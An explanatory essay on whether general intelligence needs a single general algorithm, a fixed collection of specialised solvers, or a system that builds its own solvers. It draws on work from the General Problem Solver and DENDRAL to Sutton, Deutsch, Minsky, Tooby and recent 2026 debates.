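# Does general intelligence need one general algorithm, or can a system build its own specialised problem solvers?

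## What "general" means, and three ways to achieve it

General intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including kinds the solver has never met. People have it to some degree, since the same person can learn to drive, file a tax return and play the piano. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried since the 1950s to give machines a comparable range. They usually call this goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do, or learn to do, about as wide a range of mental tasks as a person. They disagree about what would produce such a range. Some expect it to come from one method, some from a large number of specialised parts, and others from a system that makes new specialised parts as it needs them.

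Three designs would approach an unfamiliar board game differently. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces on a five-by-five grid, and whoever completes a row of three loses.

A *single general algorithm* is one step-by-step procedure that a computer can apply to every problem. To play a game such as chess, it might list the legal moves, play out many continuations of each and pick the move with the best results. It would plan a delivery schedule the same way, with only the description of the problem changed. The method also has to be efficient on real-world problems, because blindly trying every possibility will eventually solve any finite puzzle, and nobody would call that intelligent.

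A *solver-generating system* would first build a player for this game. It might run thousands of practice games, fit a function that scores a position by how close each side is to being forced into a row of three, and use that function to choose moves. This player is a *specialised solver*, meaning a program, neural circuit or trained model that works well on one class of problems and poorly elsewhere. To play chess, the system would build another solver.

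A *fixed collection* gains no new solvers and can do little outside what its existing ones cover. Suppose it holds a chess engine, a route planner and a noughts-and-crosses player. The noughts-and-crosses player is the nearest match, but it would try to get three in a row and lose.

DragonGod's LessWrong post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* contrasted one universal method with an ensemble of narrow ones. The division into three comes from a reply by gjm, who split the ensembles according to whether the system can produce new members. gjm suggested that for many purposes the important distinction is between fixed collections and the other two kinds. A later reply describes the difference as a spectrum, with humans somewhere along it. Real systems may well be mixtures, such as a set of specialists backed up by a slow general search.

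People may be mixtures too. The row-of-three game comes from *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of over 1,000 people and 121 games, nearly all new to them. In one experiment, 238 participants saw only the rules and an empty board, and estimated the chances of a draw and of a win for the first player. The researchers then tried to reproduce those estimates with simulated players. One simulated player looked a single move ahead and scored each move by how far it advanced its own goal and blocked the opponent's. A handful of simulated games between copies of this player accounted for 81% of the variation in people's judgments, about as much as the noise in the data allowed. A simulated expert, which searched about five moves deep and used a more elaborate scoring function, accounted for 65%. So novices seem to start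 with a general method that needs little computation, whereas models of expert play usually need deep search and finely tuned scoring. This fits the idea that a person begins with a general method and builds a specialised solver through practice, but the evidence is weak because all 121 games involve placing pieces on a grid, and the participants may simply have adapted a solver they already had for noughts and crosses.

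### Where the designs are easy to confuse

A system with several solvers needs a *coordinator*, which selects a solver, combines results and, in some designs, requests new solvers. The AI researcher Pei Wang has proposed a coordinator for AGI. *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (Serpico and Frixione, 2018) describes Wang's design as having a general, flexible component that runs domain-specific programs as its tools.

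If one uniform procedure builds every solver, that procedure is in a sense the general algorithm, so some of the disagreement is over words. But the two designs should still differ in *transfer*, meaning improvement on one kind of task that results from learning another. If one method solves every problem, a better method should raise performance everywhere at once. In a solver-generating system, a better chess solver does not improve the Go solver, while a better procedure for building solvers helps with each new game from then on. gjm added that, under either design, much of what a chess player learns concerns particular arrangements of chess pieces and will not carry over to Go. A failure of transfer therefore does not by itself rule out a general method.

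Every learner also needs an *inductive bias*, the assumptions that make it prefer some explanations of its data over others. A program learning tic-tac-toe from practice needs far fewer games if it assumes that a position and its mirror image are worth the same. That assumption would make it misjudge some positions if one corner of the board followed special rules. According to Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, the central mathematical fact about generality is that gains in performance require assumptions about the class of problems. They base this on the no free lunch theorem, by which all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

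### Competence and learning ability

*Competence* is what a system can do now, and *learning ability* is how well it acquires new competence. This distinction is the main theme of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, in which Chollet (2019) argues that AI research has long measured competence and mistaken it for intelligence.

Chollet argues that skill at a task shows intelligence only when the task itself is to acquire new skills across a broad range. He uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, presumably using an ability that would also have served for other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its designers may have written the skill in by hand or produced it with an enormous amount of training data. In that case, the skill largely reflects the designers' intelligence.

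Both ideas are old. Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 by the tasks a machine could perform, and later described the mind as a society of many small programs. John McCarthy, in a paraphrase that Chollet quotes, held that a machine should handle tasks it had never seen and nobody had prepared it for. Chollet traces the two ideas to opposing views of human nature, one that the mind is a collection of evolved special-purpose mechanisms and the other that it starts as a blank slate. He thinks both views are probably wrong.

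A large enough fixed collection of specialised solvers can match a general learner on any list of tasks drawn up in advance, so only a task outside the list can distinguish them.

### General, universal and human

How wide must the range be? The widest answer comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They looked for a definition that would fit dogs, robots and chatbots as well as people, and considered a human yardstick too narrow for the purpose. Intelligence, on their account, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula makes "wide" exact:

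Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simpler environments count for more, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight. This measure, called *universal intelligence*, covers far more than human tasks. It is purely theoretical, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that nobody can use it directly to test a real system.

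In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly over the difference between general and universal intelligence. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, dismissed the idea of general intelligence on a podcast. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis said that LeCun had confused general with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, reply that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say people feel general because people cannot perceive their own blind spots.

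Neither standard helps much in choosing between designs. A laptop with unlimited time and memory would meet something close to Hassabis's standard by trying out programs one after another, and no finite system could meet LeCun's. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses Legg and Hutter's definition alongside one by Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang's definition avoids the problem because it includes these limits, so designs can be compared by how much they can learn with the resources they have.

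Definitions of AGI mostly stay closer to human tasks, but they differ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. OpenAI's charter has since defined the term, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) offers a more detailed definition. Goldfeder and colleagues sort such definitions by which tasks count and whether the system must already do them or be able to learn them. Their own proposal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", drops the word "general".

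| Definition | Do or learn | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Mostly do | Nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human mind |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Both | Varied problems, including ones unknown when the system was built |
| OpenAI's charter | Do, better than people | Most economically valuable work |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Do | Mental abilities of one well-educated person, leaving out motor skills and pooled expertise |
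| Legg and Hutter | Do | All computable environments |
| Chollet | Learn, efficiently | A stated range of tasks, human-like in practice |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn, quickly | Anything important, including what people cannot do |

A big enough fixed collection of specialised problem solvers could qualify as AGI under OpenAI's wording but not under Goertzel and Pennachin's, so two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Classification schemes also differ on whether generality comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), one influential scheme from Google DeepMind sorts systems into narrow and general, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have proposed five levels of generality instead.

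A good score on a broad test also doesn't reveal a system's design. Burnell and colleagues want to compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including learning, and they deliberately measure what a system accomplishes rather than how. They would also test the whole system, including its tools. That choice affects Kriuk's (2026) argument in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that large models cover many tasks but cannot change their own structure. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, remains a transformer even when a decision tree would suit the problem better. This is true of the network, but a language model with access to a programming tool can write a decision tree and run it, which adds a new part to the whole system.

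### The General Problem Solver and the turn to knowledge

The best-known early attempt at a single general method was the General Problem Solver. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described it in a conference paper printed in Computers and Automation (1959). Their previous program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems with rules of thumb closely tied to symbolic logic. They called the new program general because it kept its problem-solving methods separate from any subject matter.

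Its main method was means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks out the most important difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that type. If the operation does not yet apply, making it applicable becomes a new goal, and the program repeats the process for that goal. The paper's everyday illustration is a parent taking a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car reduces. The car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

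Newell, Shaw and Simon showed the method at work on symbolic logic and simple trigonometric identities. For logic, they supplied twelve operations, six types of difference, a chart of which operations affect which differences, and a ranking of the differences by importance. So the method was general, but people had to specialise it by hand for every new field. Newell, Shaw and Simon did remark that a program could infer the chart for itself without much difficulty.

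The project "ultimately failed", as Raji, Bender and colleagues put it in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), but it helped to make general intelligence a goal of the field. People at the time mostly blamed the implementation and did not question the goal. Geffner recalls in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) that other hand-written AI programs of the period also tended to break down on cases their programmers had not foreseen. One response was to narrow the domain until a programmer could write down all the relevant knowledge. Programs built this way became known as expert systems.

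DENDRAL, an early and influential example, worked out the structure of molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart and records the weights of the fragments. One general component generated every chemically plausible structure, and another predicted the spectrum each would give. For the amino acid leucine, roughly 10,000 structures are conceivable and 3,275 of them are plausible. Checking partial structures against the spectrum cut the candidates to 288. This general machinery was too slow for larger problems. In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg estimated that methods specialised for one family of compounds, the amines, ran up to 30,000 times faster than the program's most general ones. "The experts usually are specialists," they wrote. In a note to Stanford's catalogue record, Feigenbaum identifies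 the paper as the first publication of the generalisation "knowledge is power".

The figure of 30,000 is an estimate of speed within one area of chemistry. It shows that generality can make a system much slower, not that generality is impossible. Specialisation also limited DENDRAL, which by its makers' account performed like a novice or worse on most of chemistry. They favoured a version of the "big switch" design, in which a coordinator sends each problem to the right specialist, but they suspected that the harder problem was how a system could acquire specialist knowledge in the first place. In *DENDRAL*, a retrospective on the project, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe automating that acquisition as its route to generality, so the project was by then aiming at a system that builds its own specialists.

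Two questions have stayed open since. The first is whether a single general algorithm, a fixed collection of solvers or a system that generates its own solvers can produce general intelligence, and what each would require. The second is whether any machine can have the kind of general intelligence humans have. Some critics say no machine can, and if they are right, none of the three designs will produce it.

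## The case for a single general algorithm that can be discovered

Although the General Problem Solver failed, several influential writers still think general intelligence has a core that somebody could discover and write down. Some argue from the record of AI research, others from the theory of computation or from the gap in intelligence between people and apes.

### Search and learning against built-in knowledge

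DENDRAL's makers concluded in 1971 that knowledge is power. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it), came to almost the opposite conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that can use more and more computation win in the long run. In his account, researchers keep building what they know about a field into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a cruder-looking method with more computing power overtakes their programs.

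Most computer-chess researchers wanted programs based on human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Twenty years later, the winning Go programs also used search, and they learned to estimate how good a position is by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, programs supplied with knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Early vision programs looked for edges or cylinder-like shapes, but researchers have since replaced these methods with neural networks.

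Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation falls exponentially over decades, but computing power hardly changes during the few years of a research project, so expert knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. Computing power that doubles every two years grows 30,000-fold in about thirty years, which would match DENDRAL's highest estimate of how much faster specialised methods ran. But the specialised program speeds up as well. And where the number of candidates multiplies with each added atom, a search that runs 30,000 times faster reaches only somewhat larger molecules.

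The winning programs were also specialists. The machine that beat Kasparov could not play Go, and it needed special hardware and software even for chess. Search and learning carried over from one field to the next, but each program still needed its own way of scoring positions or recognising sounds. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity. A system built this way could well develop many specialised solvers. The history is therefore good evidence for general learning methods, but much weaker evidence that one method goes on to solve every problem.

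Some built-in assumptions also survived. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector to every part of an image. Convolution is an inductive bias because it assumes that a cat's ear looks much the same anywhere in the picture.

### Deutsch's argument from universality

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, interprets the history of computer chess differently. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) writes that every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from restricting the program's search more narrowly to promising lines of play. The two accounts are compatible, because a learned scoring function is a way of using computation to find out which lines to ignore. But Deutsch concludes that such programs improve by becoming narrower, and that this is not progress towards AGI at all.

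David Deutsch's own argument starts from physics. In "Creative Blocks", an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he appeals to the universality of computation, the principle that a program on a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can emulate in any detail whatever the laws of physics require objects to do. The brain is a physical object, so some program can do what it does. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he added that any general-purpose computer can run every program that another can, so the hardware of brains and machines differs only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with technology.

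That leaves the software. Deutsch thinks people are special because they create explanations. They do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, an account of knowledge he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He holds that every thinking thing must do this in fundamentally the same way, and that a program either has the ability or lacks it. His book *The Beginning of Infinity* treats this ability as one of several kinds of universality. A review on Fourmilab illustrates universality with writing systems. A phonetic alphabet can spell every word made from its sounds, including words that nobody has invented yet, and adding more pictures to a picture-based script doesn't give it that ability.

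On this view, a fixed collection of solvers can never grow into a general intelligence. Deutsch writes that giving AIs more and more predetermined functions won't add up to generality. One of his examples concerns dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. If a programmer specifies a program by listing the explanations of dark matter that would count as acceptable output, the programmer has already done the explaining. In the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one reader objected that a program could generate hypotheses at random and test them against the data, without such a list. Another pointed out that this is as unworkable in practice as a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves.

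The step from hardware to software is weak. Every laptop is a universal computer before anybody has installed a useful program on it, so this kind of universality gives no reason to think that the ability to explain must also arrive all at once. Commenters in another LessWrong thread, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, add that real brains have finite memory, which limits the theories they can hold. Deutsch answers that pencils and computers extend the brain's reach. One commenter replies that the understanding would then belong to the person and the pencil together, and another that computing something is different from understanding it. With an infinite notebook and infinite time, a person could work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, and still not understand the result.

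Patel described a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a worktop and jumping at the handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. This looks a lot like guessing a solution and then testing it. Deutsch replied that genes can supply a program sophisticated enough to handle unfamiliar surroundings, as when a wolf chasing a rabbit dodges trees it has never seen. He added that no animal can tell a story. He may be right, but if he can attribute any clever behaviour short of an explanation to instinct, it is hard to see what a cat could do that would count against his view.

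### How much design the genome can carry

Deutsch reasons that if people can create explanations and apes can't, the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that researchers are missing just a single idea. Michael Nielsen makes a similar argument with numbers in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook on neural networks (LibreTexts edition). DNA has four letters, so each position, or base pair, carries two bits of information. The table gives Nielsen's figures, with the whole genome added for comparison.

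| Quantity | Working | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Human–chimpanzee difference | 125 million base pairs × 2 | 250 million |
| Part of it that concerns the brain | assumed to be half | 125 million |
| Whole human genome | 3 billion base pairs × 2 | 6 billion |
| Wiring of a human brain | 100 trillion connections, 10 numbers each | about 70 quadrillion |

English text carries about one bit per letter, so 125 million bits correspond to some 25 million words, or thirty copies of the King James Bible. Nielsen thinks a group of people could understand that much between them. The brain's wiring takes about half a billion times as much information to describe, so the genes can't specify each connection. They can specify only a broad architecture and some basic principles, which are enough for a child to grow up intelligent in a reasonable environment.

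Nielsen calls all the numbers very rough. Nobody knows what share of the differences affects the brain, and much of what matters may lie in the DNA that people and chimpanzees have in common. A reply to Deutsch in the LessWrong discussion makes this objection with letters. If intelligence needs parts A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees already have the first three, then D may be small, but it is useless alone. Counting the whole genome avoids both difficulties. It comes to about 750 megabytes, and the description of the wiring is still some 12 million times larger. (Neither count includes the living cell that reads the DNA, just as the length of a program doesn't include the computer.)

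The genome figure limits how complicated the learner that a person starts out as can be, but not how complicated or specialised an adult's brain can become through years of experience, such as reading Greek and repairing engines. It also doesn't show that the learner uses one algorithm. If evolution had divided the 125 million bits among a thousand separate mechanisms, each would still have the equivalent of 25,000 words of instructions.

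Nielsen doubts that anyone will find a program of up to a thousand lines that produces intelligence. He favours the idea of a simple algorithm anyway, mainly because it is optimistic and he thinks optimists discover more. He likes the mathematician Jack Schwartz's remark, made at a debate on AI in the 1980s, that some of the promised developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". He also finds some encouragement in the history of science. Planets, comets and tides once seemed to have little in common, and Newton explained them all with one theory of gravity.

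### Whether generality has a threshold

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the search for one simple process that would explain everything about intelligence. He described intelligence as a large system of interdependent subsystems, many of them specialised for internal functions. He compared these to the heart, which has no specific role in running down prey but which the rest of the body needs in order to work. He also distinguished being generic from being general. A neural network is generic because people can train it on all sorts of problems, but he did not regard it as a complete mind.

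Yudkowsky later defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. Optimisation here means steering events towards outcomes that the agent prefers and that would rarely happen by chance. An efficient agent does this with limited resources, and a cross-domain agent does it in fields that neither evolution nor a programmer prepared it for. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. People outdo chimpanzees at a huge variety of such tasks, and Yudkowsky infers that the tasks must share much of their underlying mental work.

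The definition describes what an intelligent system achieves, not how it is built, so it is consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier 2002 paper. A dozen mechanisms could do the shared mental work as well as a single one could. A sudden jump in ability wouldn't show whether there is one algorithm or many either, because a machine with many interdependent parts may do nothing useful until the last part is in place. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that evolution stumbled on general intelligence only after it had accumulated all the tools and subsystems it needed.

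Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), argues for a single underlying principle. In Ruthenis's view, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. Ruthenis offers two precedents. Some sets of rules for handling data are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation, while rules that fall just short cannot. A few simple requirements for consistent reasoning also determine the rules of probability, so every sound reasoner has to follow the same ones. General intelligence might be like this because the world has so many levels, from particles to markets, each with its own regularities. An agent that could not model an arbitrary new level would eventually get stuck.

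Ruthenis imagines a person who has lost all memory of noughts and crosses, is told the rules again, and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. By examining the rules, the person would see that the centre square is a good move, even before imagining any games. One of Ruthenis's names for this ability is a "heuristics generator". This is very close to a system that builds its own problem solvers, with the general algorithm as the part that builds them.

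A commenter on the post argued that the threshold may be low and already passed. Turing-completeness is a very easy standard, which general-purpose computers met decades ago, and the hard work since has been finding good programs for them. Researchers also have general planning methods, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its world, but these have brought little practical gain compared with other advances. Ruthenis replied that the crucial algorithm is useful only to a system with a rich model of the world, which earlier, simpler systems lacked.

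Human history fits poorly with a threshold, because people had modern brains long before they had anything like civilisation. Ruthenis allows for a delay between when the core algorithm forms and when its power shows. To explain hundreds of thousands of years of near-stasis, Deutsch argues that early cultures trained their children out of having new ideas. The commenter needs neither addition, because on their account people and many other animals learn in similar ways, and language let people pool what they learned, slowly at first and then faster. This seems the simpler explanation, although Ruthenis replies that language itself depends on the general algorithm.

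AI provides a more direct test because researchers can watch abilities emerge. Ruthenis wrote in 2023 that language models probably had no general core. On this view, a system would need one to invent a new field of mathematics, and a system that couldn't do so would not be much use. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt still put AI at about the level of contest problems. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that by May an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to Inc. Russia, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November.

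This rise was very fast, but other abilities did not all rise with it. Patel had once asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark. In Patel's second interview, *Grant Sanderson*, Patel concedes that Sanderson was right, because models have become better in a general way but no "aha" moment came with the medal. In February 2026, after the medal and before the results on open problems, Demis Hassabis similarly said that current systems are very good at some things and very poor at others (Observer, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). If there is a threshold, either these models are still below it, and a system can do important mathematics without general intelligence, or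 they have crossed it and the jump was hard to see. Both possibilities weaken the case for a sharp divide.

In 2019 Deutsch wrote that anyone who wants AGI will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Developers have relied on that technique to get this far. Deutsch was unimpressed by their progress in 2025, when Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person* reported his view that the sign of AGI would be a theory of general intelligence, and that no output from a machine could take its place. Yet he has accepted a test that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to him. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he would be convinced if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved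 it.

Some of this is now closer to happening. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of a set of unpublished physics problems, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day. In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran and the same model produced an 83-page paper with a new mathematical approach to quantising gravity. But physicists chose the test problems, and the gravity paper is joint work that does not provide a full theory.

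## The case that intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought there was no single idea behind intelligence, whereas Deutsch suspects that researchers are missing one. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky asked what magical trick makes people intelligent and answered, "The trick is that there is no trick." He argued that people use many imperfect methods, some evolved and others developed by each person. When one method fails, a person can try another, look at the problem differently or fall back on one that worked when they were younger.

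Minsky came to this view partly by building a robot. According to Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students gave a computer a camera and a mechanical hand in the late 1960s, and set it to copy structures made of children's blocks. This took several years and hundreds of little programs with names like Move, See and Grasp. No single method worked well. The robot could rarely make out a block's shape from the camera image alone, and also needed information about which objects it was likely to see. Minsky and Papert decided that a mind must be more like a society than the problem solver Allen Newell had recommended in 1962, which was a single personality wandering among its goals. Minsky called the society's members agents. Each is simple enough to understand and has little intelligence alone.

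The robot is weak evidence for this. It shows that the vision methods of the 1960s failed when used alone, and neural networks have since replaced most of those methods. Minsky also expected a growing mind to acquire new agents, as well as "mental managers" that find new ways to use the old ones, so his society is not quite a fixed collection. When Singh reviewed the design in 2003, few people had tried to build much of it.

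### The iron law of intelligence

*The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) proposes that any program that makes a system clever about one thing makes it stupid about others. John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection, concluded that there is no master algorithm to discover, and that general intelligence won't simply appear once computers have enough transistors. He reasoned that the universe has endless layers of structure, while a brain is tiny. A program small enough to fit in a brain has to throw away nearly all the available information and keep what matters for its own job, and another job may depend on what it threw away.

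Colour vision is a good example. Cosmides and Tooby (2002) explain in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* that a banana looks yellow at both noon and sunset, although at sunset it sends far more red light than yellow to the eye. The visual system corrects for the change using assumptions that match how natural light varies. Those assumptions fail under sodium street lamps, so red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown.

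The law is convincing where two tasks need conflicting assumptions, but doubtful as a law about all abilities. For example, learning French doesn't make anybody worse at arithmetic. Tooby also thinks intelligence grows when evolution bundles many "idiot savants" together, since the bundle does well on more problems, though never on all of them. But a bundle running on one computer is itself a program. The law therefore rules out a single program with no weaknesses, but not one with a very wide range.

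A system that bundles many specialised programs has to work out when each program, or combination of programs, will help and when it will do harm. Twenty programs have over a million possible combinations. Minsky's answer was the K-line, a connection that records which agents were active when the mind solved a problem and switches them on again when a similar problem comes up. This saves a lot of searching, but the system still has to recognise that the new problem is similar. Cosmides and Tooby point out a related difficulty with facts that are true only in some places. "The mushrooms here are edible" is useful to someone gathering food in one wood, but acting on it three miles away could kill them. They think the mind tags such facts with where, when and for whom they hold, and they call the whole system of tags and rules "scope syntax".

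The programs also have to exchange information, although each may store it in its own way. One program might record where a cup is relative to the body, and another where it is in the room. Tooby writes that the system needs common formats and translation between them. Minsky thought translation would be hardest between the simplest agents, because an agent that does very little has few states that could correspond to those of another agent. Singh explains that Minsky proposed avoiding most messages by linking the records, so that changing one position of the cup automatically updates the other.

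Specialised abilities can also conflict. Tooby once climbed halfway up a cliff in the Sierra and found that his terror of falling clashed with his need to get to safety. A compromise between the two would have left him where he was. Minsky's rule for such cases was to look for a third agent instead of compromising. *Papert's Principle* (Minsky, 1988) gives the example of a child judging quantity. One agent responds to tall things and another to thin ones. An administrator above them reports "more" for tall and "less" for thin. If somebody pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one, the water becomes both taller and thinner, so the administrator reports nothing. That leaves the decision to agents with other evidence, such as the fact that nobody added any water.

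The coordinator has to do all this work in every field the system covers, so a collection of narrow solvers may still need one part that is fairly general. Tooby answers that natural selection tested whole bundles of abilities over many generations and kept the ones that worked. This could explain how people handle cliffs, but it can't directly explain how they decide which abilities to use on a tax return, because their ancestors never had to fill one in.

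### Too many possibilities to act in time

In *Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994), Tooby and Cosmides had already made the stronger claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive. Such a mind has no built-in knowledge or procedures suited to particular kinds of problem, so it has to consider every alternative it can define. The number of alternatives grows very quickly. Ten possible actions at each of ten steps make ten billion plans, and a brain that checked a million plans a second would need almost three hours to check them all, which is too slow to escape a predator.

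Vervet monkeys have a different alarm call for each of their main predators. The call for a leopard sends them up a tree, the call for an eagle makes them look up or dive into the bushes, and the call for a snake makes them stand on their hind legs and search the grass. A single all-purpose call would be less useful, because the monkeys would not know which response to make.

A general learner would also have no single standard by which to recognise its mistakes. A woman who chose a mate with the same preferences that she used to choose food, as Cosmides and Tooby put it, would end up with a very strange mate. Avoiding relatives is right when the question is sex and wrong when the question is whether to help them. And some consequences are impossible to observe in one lifetime. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favours helping a relative only when

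C < r · B

where C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the relative, both measured in reproductive success, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so help that costs a woman the equivalent of one child is favoured only if her brother gains more than two. Nothing that she sees or hears tells her this. Her family would even teach her the wrong rule, because selection favours a mother who urges her to help whenever the brother gains more than she loses, and a brother who asks for help whenever he gains more than half of what she loses. Natural selection could detect the right rule because it compared the results over thousands of generations.

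This is a strong argument against a learner that starts with no assumptions, but hardly anybody proposes one. Even Sutton, who wants researchers to build in as little as possible, accepts convolution. The examples also concern goals more than ways of reaching them. In reinforcement learning, the same method can learn from many different rewards. Evolution could likewise have given people separate tastes, fears and attractions, along with one way of learning how to act on them. People would then judge food and mates by different standards without having an inborn solver for each. Speed doesn't require inborn solvers either, since experienced drivers have learned to brake at a red light without thinking.

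Some mental content is probably inborn. In their later chapter, Cosmides and Tooby describe experiments in which babies turned towards face-like patterns within ten minutes of birth, and others in which babies a few months old were surprised when one solid object appeared to pass through another. But a fairly general learner could also start with the assumption that objects are solid, because it is useful for tasks as different as stacking blocks, throwing spears and playing billiards.

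They also allow for general mechanisms, as long as specialised ones surround them. The later chapter distinguishes "dedicated intelligence", which solves a fixed set of problems, from "improvisational intelligence", which makes up solutions to new ones. For example, a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa improvises when he tips his arrows with a poison found only in the larvae of one local beetle species, because no instinct could be specific to that beetle. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that the mind breaks a new situation into parts of familiar kinds, such as animals and projectiles, and that only the combination is new. The specialised mechanisms supply the parts and narrow the choices, leaving few enough possibilities for general reasoning to handle.

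If Cosmides and Tooby are right, improvisation should stall when the parts themselves are new. Quantum mechanics is a hard case, because physicists invented it even though its objects resemble nothing that hunter-gatherers dealt with. On the other hand, students need years of training to learn it. Cosmides and Tooby suspect that nobody has a full account of how improvisational intelligence could have evolved or what components it needs. This is a large gap in the theory, because improvisation is what most people mean when they call human intelligence general.

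### The 2026 case for giving up generality

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv defend a similar view in their 2026 paper on superhuman adaptable intelligence, but rely less on the details of human evolution. They think the statement that people are general can mean two things, and they reject both as circular. The first is that an average educated adult can already do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about and abstract reasoning. The second is that a person can specialise in any given task, whether plumbing or advanced mathematics. In their view, each claim defines generality by what humans can do and then presents humans as the model of it.

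Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. It is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does, so they conclude that chess can't be very hard and that he impresses us because people in general are bad at it. In the podcast interview that started his argument with Hassabis, LeCun attributed this to limits of speed and memory, because people can't hold enough of the branching tree of possible moves in their heads (The Decoder). Walking seems easy to us but is hard for machines, which Goldfeder and colleagues take as a sign that evolution tuned people for survival.

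The example shows that the best human chess players fall well short of what is possible. It is much weaker evidence of how many different things people can learn. Someone could be mediocre by a computer's standards at chess, plumbing and mathematics and still have a far wider range of abilities than the program that beats them at chess.

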